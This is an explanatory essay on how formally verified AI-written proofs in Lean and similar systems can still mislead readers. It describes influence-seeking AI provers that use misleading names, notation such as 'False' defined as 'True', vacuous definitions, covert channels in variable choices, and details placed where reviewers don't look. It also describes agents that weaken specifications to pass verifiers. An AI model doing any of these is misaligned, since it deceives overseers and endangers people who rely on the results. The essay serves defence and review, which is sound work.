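# How formally verified AI outputs can still influence the people who read them

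## What a proof checker confirms and what a reader sees

Formal verification means writing a mathematical statement and its proof in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are examples. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check theorems, engineers use them to check claims about programs and chips, and AI companies now use them to check proofs that their own systems write. When a proof assistant accepts a proof, there is very good reason to believe that the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. But readers also see names, comments, an explanation and sometimes a press announcement, and the proof assistant does not check whether any of these are true or fair. The person or AI that produced the proof usually wrote them too, and they can persuade readers, mislead them or tell them something dangerous even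 when the theorem is correct.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which about ten thousand AI agents at OpenAI spent 88 hours on a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. People received a 166-page report and an announcement. The result covers the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without one. Independent mathematicians had not finished their review when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. Part of that review is to find out whether the statement in Lean matches the mathematical claim, which Lean cannot check.

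### From source file to verdict

Lean shows the general design. According to its reference manual, Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine convenient automation with a small logical core that other people could reimplement.

A user writes a source file containing definitions of terms, a formal statement of the proposition to prove, and a proof script with instructions for building the proof. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser turns the characters into syntax trees, macro expansion replaces shorthand with more basic syntax, and elaboration translates the result into a much simpler core language. The kernel, the small program that determines whether the proof is accepted, receives only this core language.

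Lean's logic treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". To check a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof term (the fully expanded proof object) and compares it with the formal statement, unfolding definitions and doing computations where needed. If the two agree, the kernel accepts the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, describes working out the type as finding out what the proof is actually a proof of.

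The proof script differs from the proof term. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, pointed out that a script tells the tool how to look for a derivation but is not one itself. The script calls on tactics, which are programs that search for proof steps. A tactic may be huge, badly written, or written by a stranger, but this doesn't affect the verdict, because whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel, a small checker. This property, called the de Bruijn criterion, lets a person ignore any bugs in the proof search and rely only on the kernel.

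The kernel accepts axioms without proof, checking only that they are well formed. Lean's logic normally uses three, which specialists regard as harmless, but a file can declare others. Lean users can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean turns it into an axiom. A theorem that depends on an earlier lemma containing `sorry` still looks finished in the editor, but the command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on.

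In daily use, "accepted" means that two blue check marks have appeared beside the theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, the marks mean that Lean elaborated the statement, using whatever syntax the file and its imports define, and that the kernel accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in those same files. This is meaningful to someone who believes that the formal statement says what its author intended and that the people who wrote the imported files were honest. The marks can also be wrong. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits showed them beside a nonsense proof. They appeared because of a flaw in Lean's text-slicing function, which is outside the kernel.

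For proofs from untrusted people or systems, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in their own file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment (a sandbox), replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the theorem the user wrote down. This is the strictest test the manual describes, but the developers list ways it can still fail. Most are technical (flaws in the logic, the kernel's code or the sandbox). The last is human error or misleading presentation in the statement the user started from.

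### Two questions, and who can answer them

That last item is an old problem. Pollack divided the question of whether to believe a machine-checked proof into two parts. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is about whether the files contain a real derivation, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is about whether the formal statement means what its author claims. No machine can settle this, because the intended meaning is informal and exists only in people's understanding.

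Pollack also said that a person has to read the outstanding assumptions, the formal statement, and every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly. They can skip the intermediate lemmas and the proof. He thought this was no harder than doing the same job for an ordinary journal article.

That seems right if the author wants the reader to succeed, but much less certain otherwise. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns about files that are logically sound and still built to fool a person, for instance by changing a definition so deep in the chain that no referee will open it. A kernel would accept such a file. Readers could in principle protect themselves by examining the core language directly, but when someone on the Lean community's chat forum (2025) asked whether people read the generated core expressions, Henrik Böving answered that they generally do not.

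People read the explanation that accompanies a formal proof. Pollack held that explanation has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, but that it may matter a great deal when a reader is trying to see that the formal theorem expresses the informal claim. Readers therefore depend most on the unchecked explanation when they judge whether the theorem and the claim match, which a proof checker cannot determine.

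### A small example

The following Lean file is invented. Suppose that an AI system, the prover, wrote it for the operators of an industrial plant.

```lean
/- Safety proof for the plant controller.
   The plant can run unsupervised. -/

def output (t : Nat) : Nat := 2 * t

theorem controller_is_safe (t : Nat) (h : t ≤ 50) :
    output t ≤ 100 := by
  unfold output
  omega
```

The definition makes `output t` equal to twice `t`, where `t` is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The theorem has a condition, `t ≤ 50`, and a conclusion, `output t ≤ 100`. The last two lines are the proof script. The first replaces `output t` with `2 * t`, and the second calls `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic with whole numbers.

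The proof term that `omega` builds is long and hard to read, but a person could write a short one by hand. It would take the number `t` and the assumption that `t ≤ 50`, and apply the library fact that doubling both sides of an inequality preserves it. The kernel would infer that this term proves 2 × `t` ≤ 2 × 50. It would then unfold `output t` into 2 × `t`, compute that 2 × 50 is 100, find that the two statements match, and accept the proof.

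| Part of the file | Who reads it | What the kernel does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The comment about running unsupervised | People only | Nothing: Lean's parser treats it as blank space |
| The name `controller_is_safe` | People, for its meaning | Uses it as a label, which no other declaration may share |
| The name `output` | People, for its meaning | Uses it as a label for looking up the definition |
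| The formula `2 * t` | Kernel and people | Uses it as the whole meaning of `output t` |
| The condition `t ≤ 50` | Kernel and people | Treats it as part of the statement |
| The conclusion `output t ≤ 100` | Kernel and people | Treats it as part of the statement |
| The letters `t` and `h` | People only | Ignores them when checking; they serve for display |
| The script lines `unfold output` and `omega` | People, and Lean's tactic programs | Never receives them |
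| The proof term | Kernel, and hardly any person | Checks it in full |

According to Lean's *Source Files and Modules*, ordinary comments count as whitespace, while documentation comments go into a side table next to the definitions and theorems. Neither kind is part of any proposition, so it doesn't matter here which one the prover used.

Strip away everything that only people read and what remains is a piece of school arithmetic: if a whole number is at most 50, its double is at most 100. The theorem contains no plant. It does not establish that `t` stays at or below 50 in operation, that 100 is a safe level, or that the real controller doubles anything. At `t` = 51 the output is 102, and the theorem has no bearing on that case. Someone could rename the theorem `controller_is_dangerous`, change every later reference to match, and the kernel would accept the file exactly as before. (How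 misleading names and notation work in realistic files, where the definitions run to thousands of lines, is a larger matter.)

Still, an operator who opens the file sees a safety proof, a theorem with "safe" in its name, and two blue check marks. The marks correctly show that the arithmetic was verified, but the operator may well assume they also cover the comment.

### Persuasion, manipulation and information hazards

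Three kinds of effect on a reader need separate words.

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. Suppose the comment in the file had been "The bound needs `t ≤ 50`, and the sensor log suggests that this holds." The operator can check the sensor log, so there is nothing wrong with this influence.

Manipulation works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting a weakness in it. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to define it, but a useful test is whether the influence would lose its force once the person saw how it worked. The name `controller_is_safe` is manipulative by that test if the prover picked it because operators skim. People can also be manipulated with true statements. The plant might really be fit to run unsupervised, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The comment would then be true, but readers would still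 be wrong to think that someone had proved it.

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, and it doesn't require deception or misunderstanding. A correct, clearly explained proof that a widely used security system has a particular weakness leaves its readers better informed, and the harm comes from what some of them then do. Better labelling would not prevent this harm, although it would help a good deal with the plant operator.

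The kind of prover that wrote the file also matters. An honest prover tries to produce a valid proof and help the reader understand it correctly. It might have called the theorem `double_le_hundred` and added a comment that nothing in the file limits `t`. A careless prover also produces a valid proof, but it writes the surrounding words without checking them against the statement. A language model could easily add the line about running unsupervised only because similar files often contain one. A prover seeking influence chooses the words for their effect, and writes that line because an operator who believes it will send the night shift home.

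The careless prover and the one seeking influence could produce identical files, and the kernel would return the same result for both, so a single file doesn't reveal which prover wrote it. The difference shows up over many files. Careless mistakes fall more or less at random with respect to what reviewers check, so a second reader or a few spot checks will catch a fair share of them. A prover that has information about how reviewers work can put misleading details where they don't look, and a low rate of detected problems is then weak evidence that there are few.

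The Lean manual makes a related distinction for a different purpose. It calls an attempt "honest" if the goal is a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes, so the careless prover counts as honest. It calls code "malicious" if it goes out of its way to trick the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. That is a sensible default for deciding how strictly to check. But the resulting countermeasures protect the check itself, and a prover that seeks to influence readers doesn't need to attack the check. The invented file would pass comparator, provided the user had written down the same statement, because its proof is valid.

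### Where the worry comes from

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) imagines a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists, hostile to humanity, and shut in a bottle. Its owner can talk to it only through a filter, which the owner can program to do anything to the genie's messages. The owner can also reward the genie by releasing it into another world or punish it by destroying it. Christiano asks whether there is any safe way to get useful work out of the genie.

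Christiano's first idea was to ask only for answers that a machine can check. The owner demands a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, and the filter throws away everything that is not a valid proof. Christiano saw at once that this was not enough, because a valid proof might still encode a terrible threat that would trick people into giving the genie more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. His next filter told the owner only whether a valid answer had arrived. It was part of a longer scheme that he later disowned.

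A commenter under the post made the point more precisely, saying that the proof checker already takes care of incorrect information and that the danger is correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you." These degrees of freedom are whatever the prover can vary while the proof stays valid.

Even the invented file has several such choices. The prover could replace the letters `t` and `h` with any two different letters of the alphabet, which gives 26 × 25 = 650 possibilities. The kernel accepts them all equally, so the choice can carry a little over 9 bits of information. A long proof with a thousand independently chosen letters could carry about 4,700 bits, enough for a hundred words or so of plain English under a simple code. In Lean a secret code is hardly necessary, because names in special quotation marks can contain almost any characters,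 and a whole sentence can serve as the name of a theorem. The proof itself is also a choice. In a companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano observed that when a question has several correct answers, the AI can influence people through which one it gives.

Readers of the companion post disagreed about how seriously to take the original threat, using the example of a textbook that a hostile AI might write. One doubted that words and diagrams on a printed page, read slowly in the usual way, could rapidly and reliably "hack" any human being. Another replied that books have won people over before, and that a reader might not notice a gap in the argument if a very able writer had covered it well. Neither offered evidence, and a text that takes control of whoever reads it remains speculation.

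In the plant file, the prover achieves its aim if a tired operator believes one sentence in the comment it wrote. The prover does not have to be more intelligent than the operator. This weaker version of Christiano's worry is more useful to study because researchers can test it on ordinary readers with ordinary text.

### When the checker itself is wrong

Both versions of the worry assume that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. In July 2026 Lean's checker accepted such a proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about a simple rule for whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. De Moura's postmortem, as excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attributes this to a missing check in the kernel's code, not a fault in the underlying logic.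 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Lean's release notes (2026) add that even comparator had been vulnerable. An older copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, had also accepted Kumar's file, because of a second, unrelated bug. This does not refute the idea of checking everything twice, since the false proof needed a separate defect in each program and, as Lean's slides (2026) put it, disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions past soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Kumar fooled nobody for long, and according to *can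 you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, he was not trying to. The post says that he knew about the bug and that anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheat. It also contains a wager that within a year a false proof will get past both AI and human reviewers.

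## Names, notation and definitions inside the checked statement

From here on, we assume the checker makes no mistakes. A reader can still mistake a true theorem for a different one. The kernel checks a formula in the computer's memory, but the reader reads text on a screen, which may not match the formula. Even if it does, the text will contain terms defined elsewhere, and a reader who relies on their names may misunderstand them.

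### From the stored formula to the screen

A proof assistant stores a formula as a tree, with the main operation at the top and the parts it applies to on the branches below. A parser turns typed text into such a tree, and a pretty-printer turns the tree back into text. Pollack thought that people who discussed small kernels often overlooked these two programs. He argued that you can't believe any result on the screen unless you know how the text relates to the tree, no matter how well the kernel handles trees. He conceded that flexible notation may help people while they build proofs, but he wanted every system to also have an official syntax that was simple enough to explain formally and that the system could both print and read.

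Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, turned this into a test. A system passes if it can print a formula φ, read the printed text back in, and get the same formula, so that parse(print(φ)) = φ. He named this property Pollack-consistency. Ken Kubota (2017), in a mailing list post about the paper, mentions that it examines Isabelle and other systems, and was amused at how far Wiedijk had stretched the printer and parser of HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant.

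*Stateless HOL* (Wiedijk, 2011) presents a modified version of HOL Light in which two different constants can appear under the same name. Ordinary HOL Light forbids redefining a constant, because a user could otherwise define X as 0, keep the theorem X = 0, redefine X as 1, and combine the two theorems to prove 0 = 1. Redefinition is safe in Wiedijk's version because each constant carries its own definition. The kernel treats the old X and the new X as different constants and will not combine the theorems, but both constants are displayed as X. Anyone who copies the old theorem and types it back in gets a false statement about the new X. A person who reads the two theorems side by side might also think the kernel had proved 0 = 1, although it never will.

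Missing types can have the same effect. In HOL Light every variable has a type, which fixes what kind of thing it stands for. One type, usually called `unit`, has exactly one member, so any two members of `unit` are equal. A printer that leaves out the types would show this theorem as `∀x y. x = y`, or "any two things are equal". If someone enters that text back into HOL Light, it becomes a false claim about every type.

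Printing every type would prevent this, but it would make even short formulas hard to read. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) therefore proposes printing only enough type annotations for the system to recover the original formula. Isabelle already includes code for this, written by Smolka, Blanchette and colleagues, which several other tools reuse. Yet the Isabelle2025-2 release wrongly drops the annotation from certain pairs of constants, and it prints the empty list of natural numbers as a plain `[]`, which could be an empty list of anything. These are ordinary, unintentional faults in a mature system.

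A system can also use Wiedijk's test to repair its output. Before it shows a formula, it can read the printed text back in and add types and brackets until the result matches the original formula.

### Faithful display

Mark Adams, who built a proof assistant called HOL Zero, found a gap in the test. A printer could show "false" as "true" and "true" as "false", and still pass if the parser made the same swap when reading the text back. Such a printer lacks a stronger property that Adams, quoted by Kubota, calls faithfulness. A display is faithful if the text on the screen means what the kernel checked.

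Half of Adams's swap takes one line in Lean. The following file is invented.

```lean
notation "False" => True

theorem anything_goes : False := trivial
```

The first line makes Lean parse the word `False` as the proposition `True`. The kernel therefore checks a theorem stating `True`, which `trivial`, a proof from Lean's library, proves. Lean also uses the new notation for display, so it shows the theorem as `False`, which a sound system must never prove. Typing that text back into the same file gives the proposition that Lean stored, so this theorem passes Wiedijk's test. `#print axioms` also shows nothing suspicious. Printing formulas without custom notation reveals `True`, but a reader has to think of doing this.

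Kubota reproduced Adams's scenario in R0, a small system of his own. R0 had seemed well protected, because its test run prints every proof, reads the output back in, and stops if the second round differs from the first. R0 first displayed a formula as T, for true. Kubota then deleted the definitions of T and F and gave the name F to that same formula, and R0 displayed it as F. R0 allows this only when started with an option that permits deleting definitions.

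HOL Zero's parser and printer are designed to display formulas faithfully. Two different variables in a HOL formula can have the same name if their types differ. HOL Zero's type inference allows for this, and its printer adds just enough annotations to tell the variables apart. In a mailing-list thread that Schmalz began, Lars Noschinski describes a further aim of stopping anyone from reconfiguring the parser and printer in a way that confuses the user. The `notation` line above depends on the ability to reconfigure them. Kubota thought protection against a malicious user was probably possible only in less interactive systems such as HOL Zero and R0, so people who want Lean's or Isabelle's conveniences may have to do without that protection.

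No program can fully test for faithfulness, because faithfulness depends on how a person understands the text. Someone has to study how the printer works, but only once for each system rather than for every theorem.

A proof checker must also display its verdict correctly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of proof checkers that AI agents wrote and formally verified. In one of them, testers swapped the commands that end the program with a success or a failure. The altered checker still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The verification had covered the checker's reasoning but not the step from its conclusion to the word on the screen. In the repaired version, the function that prints "verified" requires a proof that the claim holds. A few lines that write the text remain outside the proof, and the system records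 their exact content to detect any change.

### Definitions that empty a theorem

A faithful display still shows defined terms by name. Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, gives a striking example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Thomas Hales and an international team finished the formal proof in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work. The proof of the main text alone ran to around 450,000 lines, and this is the theorem at the end of it:

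```
|- import_tame_classification /\ the_nonlinear_inequalities
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

In words, if the first two propositions hold, then so does the third. The statement doesn't mention spheres, so to find out what the team proved, a reader has to open the definition of `the_kepler_conjecture`, then the definitions it uses, and so on. An error at any level would mean the project had proved something else. The two conditions need the same care. The team established one with a program generated from Isabelle and the other in about 600 separate HOL Light sessions.

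Adams found that the major formalisations had received little or no independent scrutiny of this kind. Anyone could download the files and run them, but he didn't think watching output scroll past was much of a check. He proposed that sceptical outside experts audit such proofs without relying on the team's reputation.

The worst definitions leave a theorem with no content. In this invented Lean file, someone wants to show that approved doses of a drug do no harm.

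```lean
def ApprovedDose (d : Nat) : Prop := d < 10 ∧ 20 < d

def harm (d : Nat) : Nat := 5 * d

theorem approved_dose_is_harmless (d : Nat) (h : ApprovedDose d) :
    harm d = 0 := by
  unfold ApprovedDose at h
  omega
```

No number is both below 10 and above 20, so no dose counts as approved. The theorem is vacuously true, meaning that it holds because it never applies to anything. The tactic `omega` uses only the contradiction in the condition `h`, so the same proof still works if you change the conclusion to `harm d = 1000`. An honest author who meant doses between 10 and 20 could have reversed both inequality signs by mistake.

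*A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013), which tested proof tools on theorems about auctions, warns that a machine proof may succeed for this reason. It adds that the same thing happens on a larger scale when a set of axioms is inconsistent, since every theorem then follows. Hets, one of the tools it covers, can run other provers to check whether the axioms are consistent.

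In the dose example, the impossible condition is at least near the theorem. But Lean also lets a file declare variables and assumptions once, well above the theorems that use them, where someone who reads only the theorem would not see them. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, lists contradictory variables declared this way among the simple ways an AI could make a worthless proof look believable.

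ACL2, a proof assistant based on the programming language Lisp, provides a more blatant case. Its `defttag` command opens a section in which the user, rather than ACL2, is responsible for soundness. Someone who uses it to change what `+` does can get ACL2 to accept that 1 + 1 = 3. This isn't really a false theorem, because the plus sign no longer means addition, but only a reader who knows about the change can tell. A careful reviewer can search the files for `defttag`, although a wrong definition written in the normal way has no such marker to search for.

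An AI system can produce empty theorems without being hostile. Philipp assumes that an agent rewarded for passing a verifier may weaken the specification (the formal description of what a program should do) until it is trivial. A trivial specification is easier to prove, and the verifier still accepts the proof.

A simple way to check whether a theorem is completely empty is to ask the prover for one example that meets its conditions, such as a number `d` for which `ApprovedDose d` holds. Here none exists. But this test can miss a definition that some number satisfies but that is still wrong. If `ApprovedDose d` meant `d = 0`, an example would exist, and the theorem would still have nothing to do with real doses. Testing more examples helps, especially ones the definition should reject. In Philipp's system, reviewing agents search each specification for counterexamples, which then become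 permanent tests. In the discussion that Rute began, Joseph Myers similarly wants a new definition to come with enough proved facts to justify confidence that it means what its author intended. All of these methods can miss an error if nobody thinks of the case that would reveal it.

Another response is to write few new definitions and take the rest from a shared library that many people have used. Pollack expected that once there were accepted formal definitions of basic mathematical notions, nobody would need to ask whether a string of symbols expressed a famous theorem. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already provides such definitions for many notions, but open problems often need more. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of unsolved problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting material still to be moved into Mathlib. Yaël Dillies, whom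 DeepMind pays to work on this, was then concentrating on random and planar graphs.

### How names affect understanding

Someone who sees `ApprovedDose` or `the_kepler_conjecture` already has an idea of what the name means, and so may never read its definition. As with `controller_is_safe`, the meaning a reader takes from the name does not affect the kernel's check.

Nobody seems to have measured how often names mislead readers of formal theorems. A basic experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show Lean users the same theorem with accurate, neutral or misleading names, let them open any definition, and ask what the theorem establishes. They should also record who opens the definitions, since misleading names do little harm if most readers look anyway. Without such data, the claim that names mislead readers rests on common sense, which is still reason enough not to let an untrusted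 prover name the terms in a statement that people will rely on.

### Fixing the statement in advance

The most direct protection is for a person to write the statement before the prover starts work. Flyspeck used a version of this approach. Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. Contributors could use any proof method, provided the script added no axioms and ended with the agreed lemma under the agreed name.

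Lean's comparator automates the same idea:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file. It contains the theorem and any definitions that the theorem needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The prover supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name and a complete proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run programs of its own while Lean processes it.
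4. Comparator compares the two theorems in Lean's core language, including the definitions that their statements depend on. It rejects the solution if any of these differ.
5. It works out which axioms the proof uses and rejects any that the trusted person has not allowed. This also catches a leftover `sorry`.
6. It sends the proof to a kernel running outside the sandbox, which checks it again from the beginning.

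The file that turned `False` into `True` would fail at the fourth step because a trusted challenge file would contain the real `False`, which the solution's notation cannot affect. The prover also can't replace a definition fixed in the challenge file with an empty one. It can still give misleading names to the extra lemmas and definitions inside its proof, but nobody needs to read those to know what the theorem means.

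In the discussion that Rute began, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover V2 paper (2025), about an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a search command called `apply?` failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` and gave no warning. Listing the axioms each proof used would have revealed the `sorry`.

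According to Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit the kernel bug fixed on 22 July only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so this bug did not affect it, although the bug behind the false Collatz proof did.

Comparator cannot determine whether the challenge file is right. If a trusted person had written the faulty definition of `ApprovedDose`, comparator would accept the proof that approved doses are harmless. Rute notes that challenge files for open problems can likewise misstate the problem. Philipp's system has the same limit. It locks each specification after review so that the agents working on the proof can't change it, but he notes that the locked specification may be wrong.

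People who write their own statements will make mistakes, but the prover doesn't choose those mistakes. A mistake may make the theorem false, in which case the prover will fail and somebody will investigate, or it may make the theorem too easy, which a surprisingly short proof can reveal. Neither signal is reliable, and a prover that detects a mistake can exploit it. But it can't place one where reviewers are least likely to look.

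This protection works best for famous problems. Elliot Glazer imagines a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and learn at once whether Lean accepts it. He believes people have examined Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis thoroughly enough for this. But even a famous problem may have several versions, as Gusev and Bernal Neira explain for Navier–Stokes, and comparator can't determine which one the public has in mind.

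Timothy Chow thinks that an ordinary lemma or theorem in a new paper is considerably harder to deal with than a well-known open problem, because even with a cooperative author, an average referee will struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the text. He suggests working on well-known open problems first. But most new mathematics consists of results that nobody stated in advance, and the same will be true of theorems that AI systems discover for themselves. The prover usually writes the first formal statement of such a theorem and the definitions it depends on. If a person copies these into the challenge file without working through them, comparator will compare the prover's statement with itself.

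## Explanations and manuscripts that accompany a checked proof

Even after a person has confirmed that the formal statement and every definition it depends on are right, most people will learn about the theorem from other texts. Mathematicians read a manuscript that explains the argument in ordinary mathematical English, journalists read an announcement, and the public reads news coverage. Readers may trust these texts more because they know a machine has checked the proof.

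It is reasonable, up to a point, to trust an explanation more because the proof it accompanies has been checked. A reader might think a new AI system is as likely to be skilled as unskilled, and expect a skilled system to prove a certain hard theorem nine times in ten and an unskilled one once in ten. After seeing a valid proof, that reader should put the chance that the system is skilled at 90 per cent. A skilled system presumably also makes fewer mistakes in its explanations. But the reader might also suspect that one skilled system in ten chooses its words for their effect on readers. The valid proof gives no reason to revise that suspicion, because honest and influence-seeking systems of equal skill will produce valid proofs equally often.

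### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. The results range from limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space to the difficulty of a problem related to post-quantum cryptography. According to OpenAI, the model found the arguments, people worked with it to write them up as manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

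*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026), a post on a technology company's blog, reports that the ten main Lean files contained no `sorry` and no added axioms. An accompanying list named the twelve main formal statements and the file that held each one. Readers could learn what Lean had confirmed from those statements and their definitions, without reading the 249 pages of manuscript. The list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which noze took to mean that peer review had not begun.

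*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three claims that reached the public together. The formal claim is the proposition encoded in Lean. The published claim is the theorem the manuscript states and argues for. The advertised claim is the wider achievement people attribute to the theorem. To check whether the formal claim matches the published one, a reader has to answer Pollack's question, "What theorem is it?" The advertised claim concerns novelty, importance and credit, so judging it also requires knowledge of the earlier literature.

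For the result on non-sofic groups, the advertised claim was wrong even though the proof passed formal checking. Groups are basic objects in algebra, and a group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. The formal claim is that a non-sofic group exists, and Lean accepted a proof of it. The published claim is the corresponding theorem in the manuscript, in which the reviewers found no substantive error. The advertised claim, in the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), was that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues traced the key step to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians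 had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's publicity for the rest of the problem.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, made a harsher complaint about the sphere-packing result. He said the manuscript took an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written and presented it as original, and that this pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and reworded the sentence about the decade without progress.

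Neither complaint casts doubt on the Lean proofs. Lean does not check who had an idea first, so a theorem can pass every formal test while its announcement gives a false history, which others can then repeat. In its post of 1 August, noze said it had no standing to judge the mathematics and called the Lean certificates the most solid part of the announcement. The same post described the problems as "stalled for at least a decade". Its author may well have repeated that line even if there had been no certificates, so the post illustrates how trust in the proofs could spread to the history but is not evidence that it did.

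### What the audit found

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on the manuscript's ten chapters, as the collection stood on 27 August. They distinguish a confirmed error from three lesser problems: a gap nobody has filled, a derivation the author left out but a reader can recover, and a step no reviewer has checked deeply enough to judge. They found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any of the main results. The table gives the main reservation about each result.

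| Chapter and subject | Reports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sphere packing | 2 | Reviewers did not rederive every analytic estimate |
| 2. Binary and spherical codes | 2 | Some technical steps need a specialist |
| 3. Non-sofic groups | 2 | Conventions and nested parameters need careful matching |
| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Few reviewers have looked |
| 5. Arithmetic circuits | 3 | Novelty and credit need a separate judgement |
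| 6. Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | None confirmed; the reviewers withdrew an objection |
| 7. Closest vector problem | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several analytic steps are too compressed to check fully |
| 9. Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 1 | Few reviewers have looked |
| 10. Extremal graph theory | 2 | One optimisation needs its steps written out |

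The eighteen reports did not necessarily come from eighteen independent reviewers, and nobody claims to have reproduced all ten proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki, who summarise the reports, also organised the review project, took part in the audit of Chapter 6, and used generative AI to help write their article. They disclose all this and say they are not independent of the reports. Their article is more useful as an organised record of what people checked than as independent confirmation.

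Chapter 8 is about convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates in their interior. The theorem gives the largest volume such a shape can have in *n* dimensions, (*n* + 1)ⁿ/*n*!, which is 9/2 in the plane. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps in the manuscript were too brief to verify independently, but offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified.

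Lean had accepted a complete proof of this theorem. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the manuscript's argument has a gap. The reviewer's reservation matters to anyone who wants to learn from the printed argument or reuse part of it, and the kernel's check of the formal proof doesn't help them.

In Chapter 6 the mistake was in the review. The chapter concerns two players who play many copies of a game at once. A lemma there includes this condition, where W_i means that the players win game *i*, W_D means that they have won all the games in a set D, and δ is a threshold:

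```
average, over the games i outside D, of P(not W_i | W_D)  >  δ
```

In the manuscript, a bar over W_i means "not". Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. If the players lose each remaining game with probability 0.2, the lemma's condition compares 0.2 with δ in the manuscript, but 0.8 with δ in the damaged copy. An early audit concluded that the condition was reversed. This objection was plausible for the damaged formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

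Manuscripts, like the output of Lean's printer discussed earlier, can therefore be displayed inaccurately. A critic of a proof has to check the original document, especially when the objection depends on a sign or a bar.

Some later work supports a theorem without relying on its manuscript. The closest vector problem is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem is that, under standard assumptions, even getting within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the smallest distance is hard. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a later preprint by Song raises the factor to *n*^(1/8−ε), where ε can be any small positive number. When *n* is a million, OpenAI's factor is about 1.04 and Song's is just under 5.6. If Song's proof is valid and uses matching definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion follows from it, regardless of any errors in the 249-page manuscript.

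### A checked theorem beside a different written proof

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". This is fair if "its" refers to the theorem in Lean, but many readers will have taken the word to refer to the proof in the manuscript.

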